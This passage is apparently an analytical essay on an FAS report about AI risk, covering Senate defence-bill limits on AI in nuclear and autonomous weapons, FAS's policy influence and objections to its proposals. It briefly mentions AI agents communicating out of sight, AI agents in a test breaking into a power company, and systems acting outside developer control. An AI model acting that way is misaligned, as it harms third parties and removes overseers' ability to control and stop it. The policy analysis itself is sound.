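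Some of these military limits have a better chance of becoming law through the annual defence bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they select targets. The military would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a single repository. The text largely follows a bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Slotkin's was one of several other bills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

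The draft comes closest of all these proposals to FAS's rules for deployment, but it lacks the ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on AI choosing nuclear targets, and it covers domestic surveillance less fully than the other Democratic bills. It would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

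The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include firm limits in the final bill, so the Senate committee's text may still be changed or dropped.

### Evidence of the project's influence

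FAS had access to policymakers. Besides its workshops, it gave six briefings to policymakers and their offices and one to the press. The contributors it names include officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The FAS press release for the gala lists Slotkin and four members of the House as invited guests. One of the four, Representative Jim Himes, was due to speak on a panel.

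An invitation shows only whom FAS wanted to reach, and awards honour work that legislators have already done. Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act and Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act before the May gala, so the final report cannot have prompted either bill. The legislators may even have influenced FAS.

The Senate committee's defence bill and the burst of activity in September are more likely to have come from other causes than from *Converging Risks*. The committee finished the bill less than a month after the paper came out, and both address incident reports and human judgement. But members of Congress had sought the ban on AI nuclear launches since 2023, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's own directive. Solender links the September activity to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and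 Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cites the summer's break-ins.

In October FAS announced a new group of AI safety policy fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. Their subjects include testing models for government use, protecting against biological threats, and training people to keep AI safe, all of which overlap with the report. Clara Langevin, who wrote the announcement, is also a named contributor to the project. But the fellowship had earlier cohorts, and Langevin presents the new one as a response to the events of the summer. The fellowship is evidence that FAS is still working on these subjects, though that is a much smaller achievement than changing a law.

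The available evidence shows that FAS reached the right people, but not whether it influenced them. Stronger evidence would be a statement from an official crediting the project with a decision, or a bill that included one of its more unusual proposals.

### Objections to the list

The foundation and pillars contain 32 headings, from chip controls to war games, and none includes a cost estimate. The summary tables add 23 questions about how to carry them out, including "What authority and resources are needed?" A legislator with money for one programme would learn that both CAISI and hospital security matter, but not which to fund. This is a serious omission because the report is built on a risk formula originally meant to help officials spend money well.

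FAS can reply that it wrote a framework and that the papers it cites contain more detailed plans. It also argues that the pillars depend on one another, since testing informs the rules for models and resilience covers what the rules miss. That is a reason to keep every pillar, but FAS could still say which measure should come first. It partly sets an order by calling government capacity the foundation and measurement "an immediate task".

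Another objection is that American measures do not bind foreign developers. A company in China has no reason to follow the White House accord, and anyone can download an open-weight model wherever its developer is based. This is a strong objection to access limits and safety plans. Chip controls, however, can make it harder for foreign developers to train large models, and resilience measures and screening of DNA orders work no matter who built the model.

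FAS also wants governments to exchange warnings about AI, with agreed terms for different kinds of incident and a procedure for emergencies. Such a channel would matter most between the United States and China. If AI agents in an American company's test broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could not tell from the intrusion alone whether Washington had ordered it. A quick message that explained the accident and helped them shut the agents out might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be believed, Washington would have to share records of what the agents did, which might reveal how the model works. FAS raises the problem of protecting secrets even for exchanges between allies.

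### Where risk is easiest to reduce

FAS titles part of its conclusion "Where Risk Reduction Is Most Tractable", but that part lists the foundation and all five pillars again. FAS comes closest to choosing among them when it says that stronger institutions are "often where the most meaningful risk reduction occurs".

The events of 2026 support two narrower measures, compulsory reporting of near misses and funding for people who repair known weaknesses. OpenAI had months of warning that its agents were communicating, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Outsiders could have examined such cases sooner if the companies had been required to report them. In software, according to the ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's models, only about 4 per cent of those reported had confirmed repairs, so more money for fixing flaws would do more good than more money for finding them.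 Neither measure requires officials to settle what AI will become, and the Senate's military repository offers a model for the reporting requirement.

These measures would do little once a system was acting outside its developer's control. Someone would then need to be able to stop it, even if it was running inside the company that built it. FAS recommends researching shutdown mechanisms and running exercises to find out who has the legal authority to use them. The accord's deadlines leave the decision to shut a system down with the companies.
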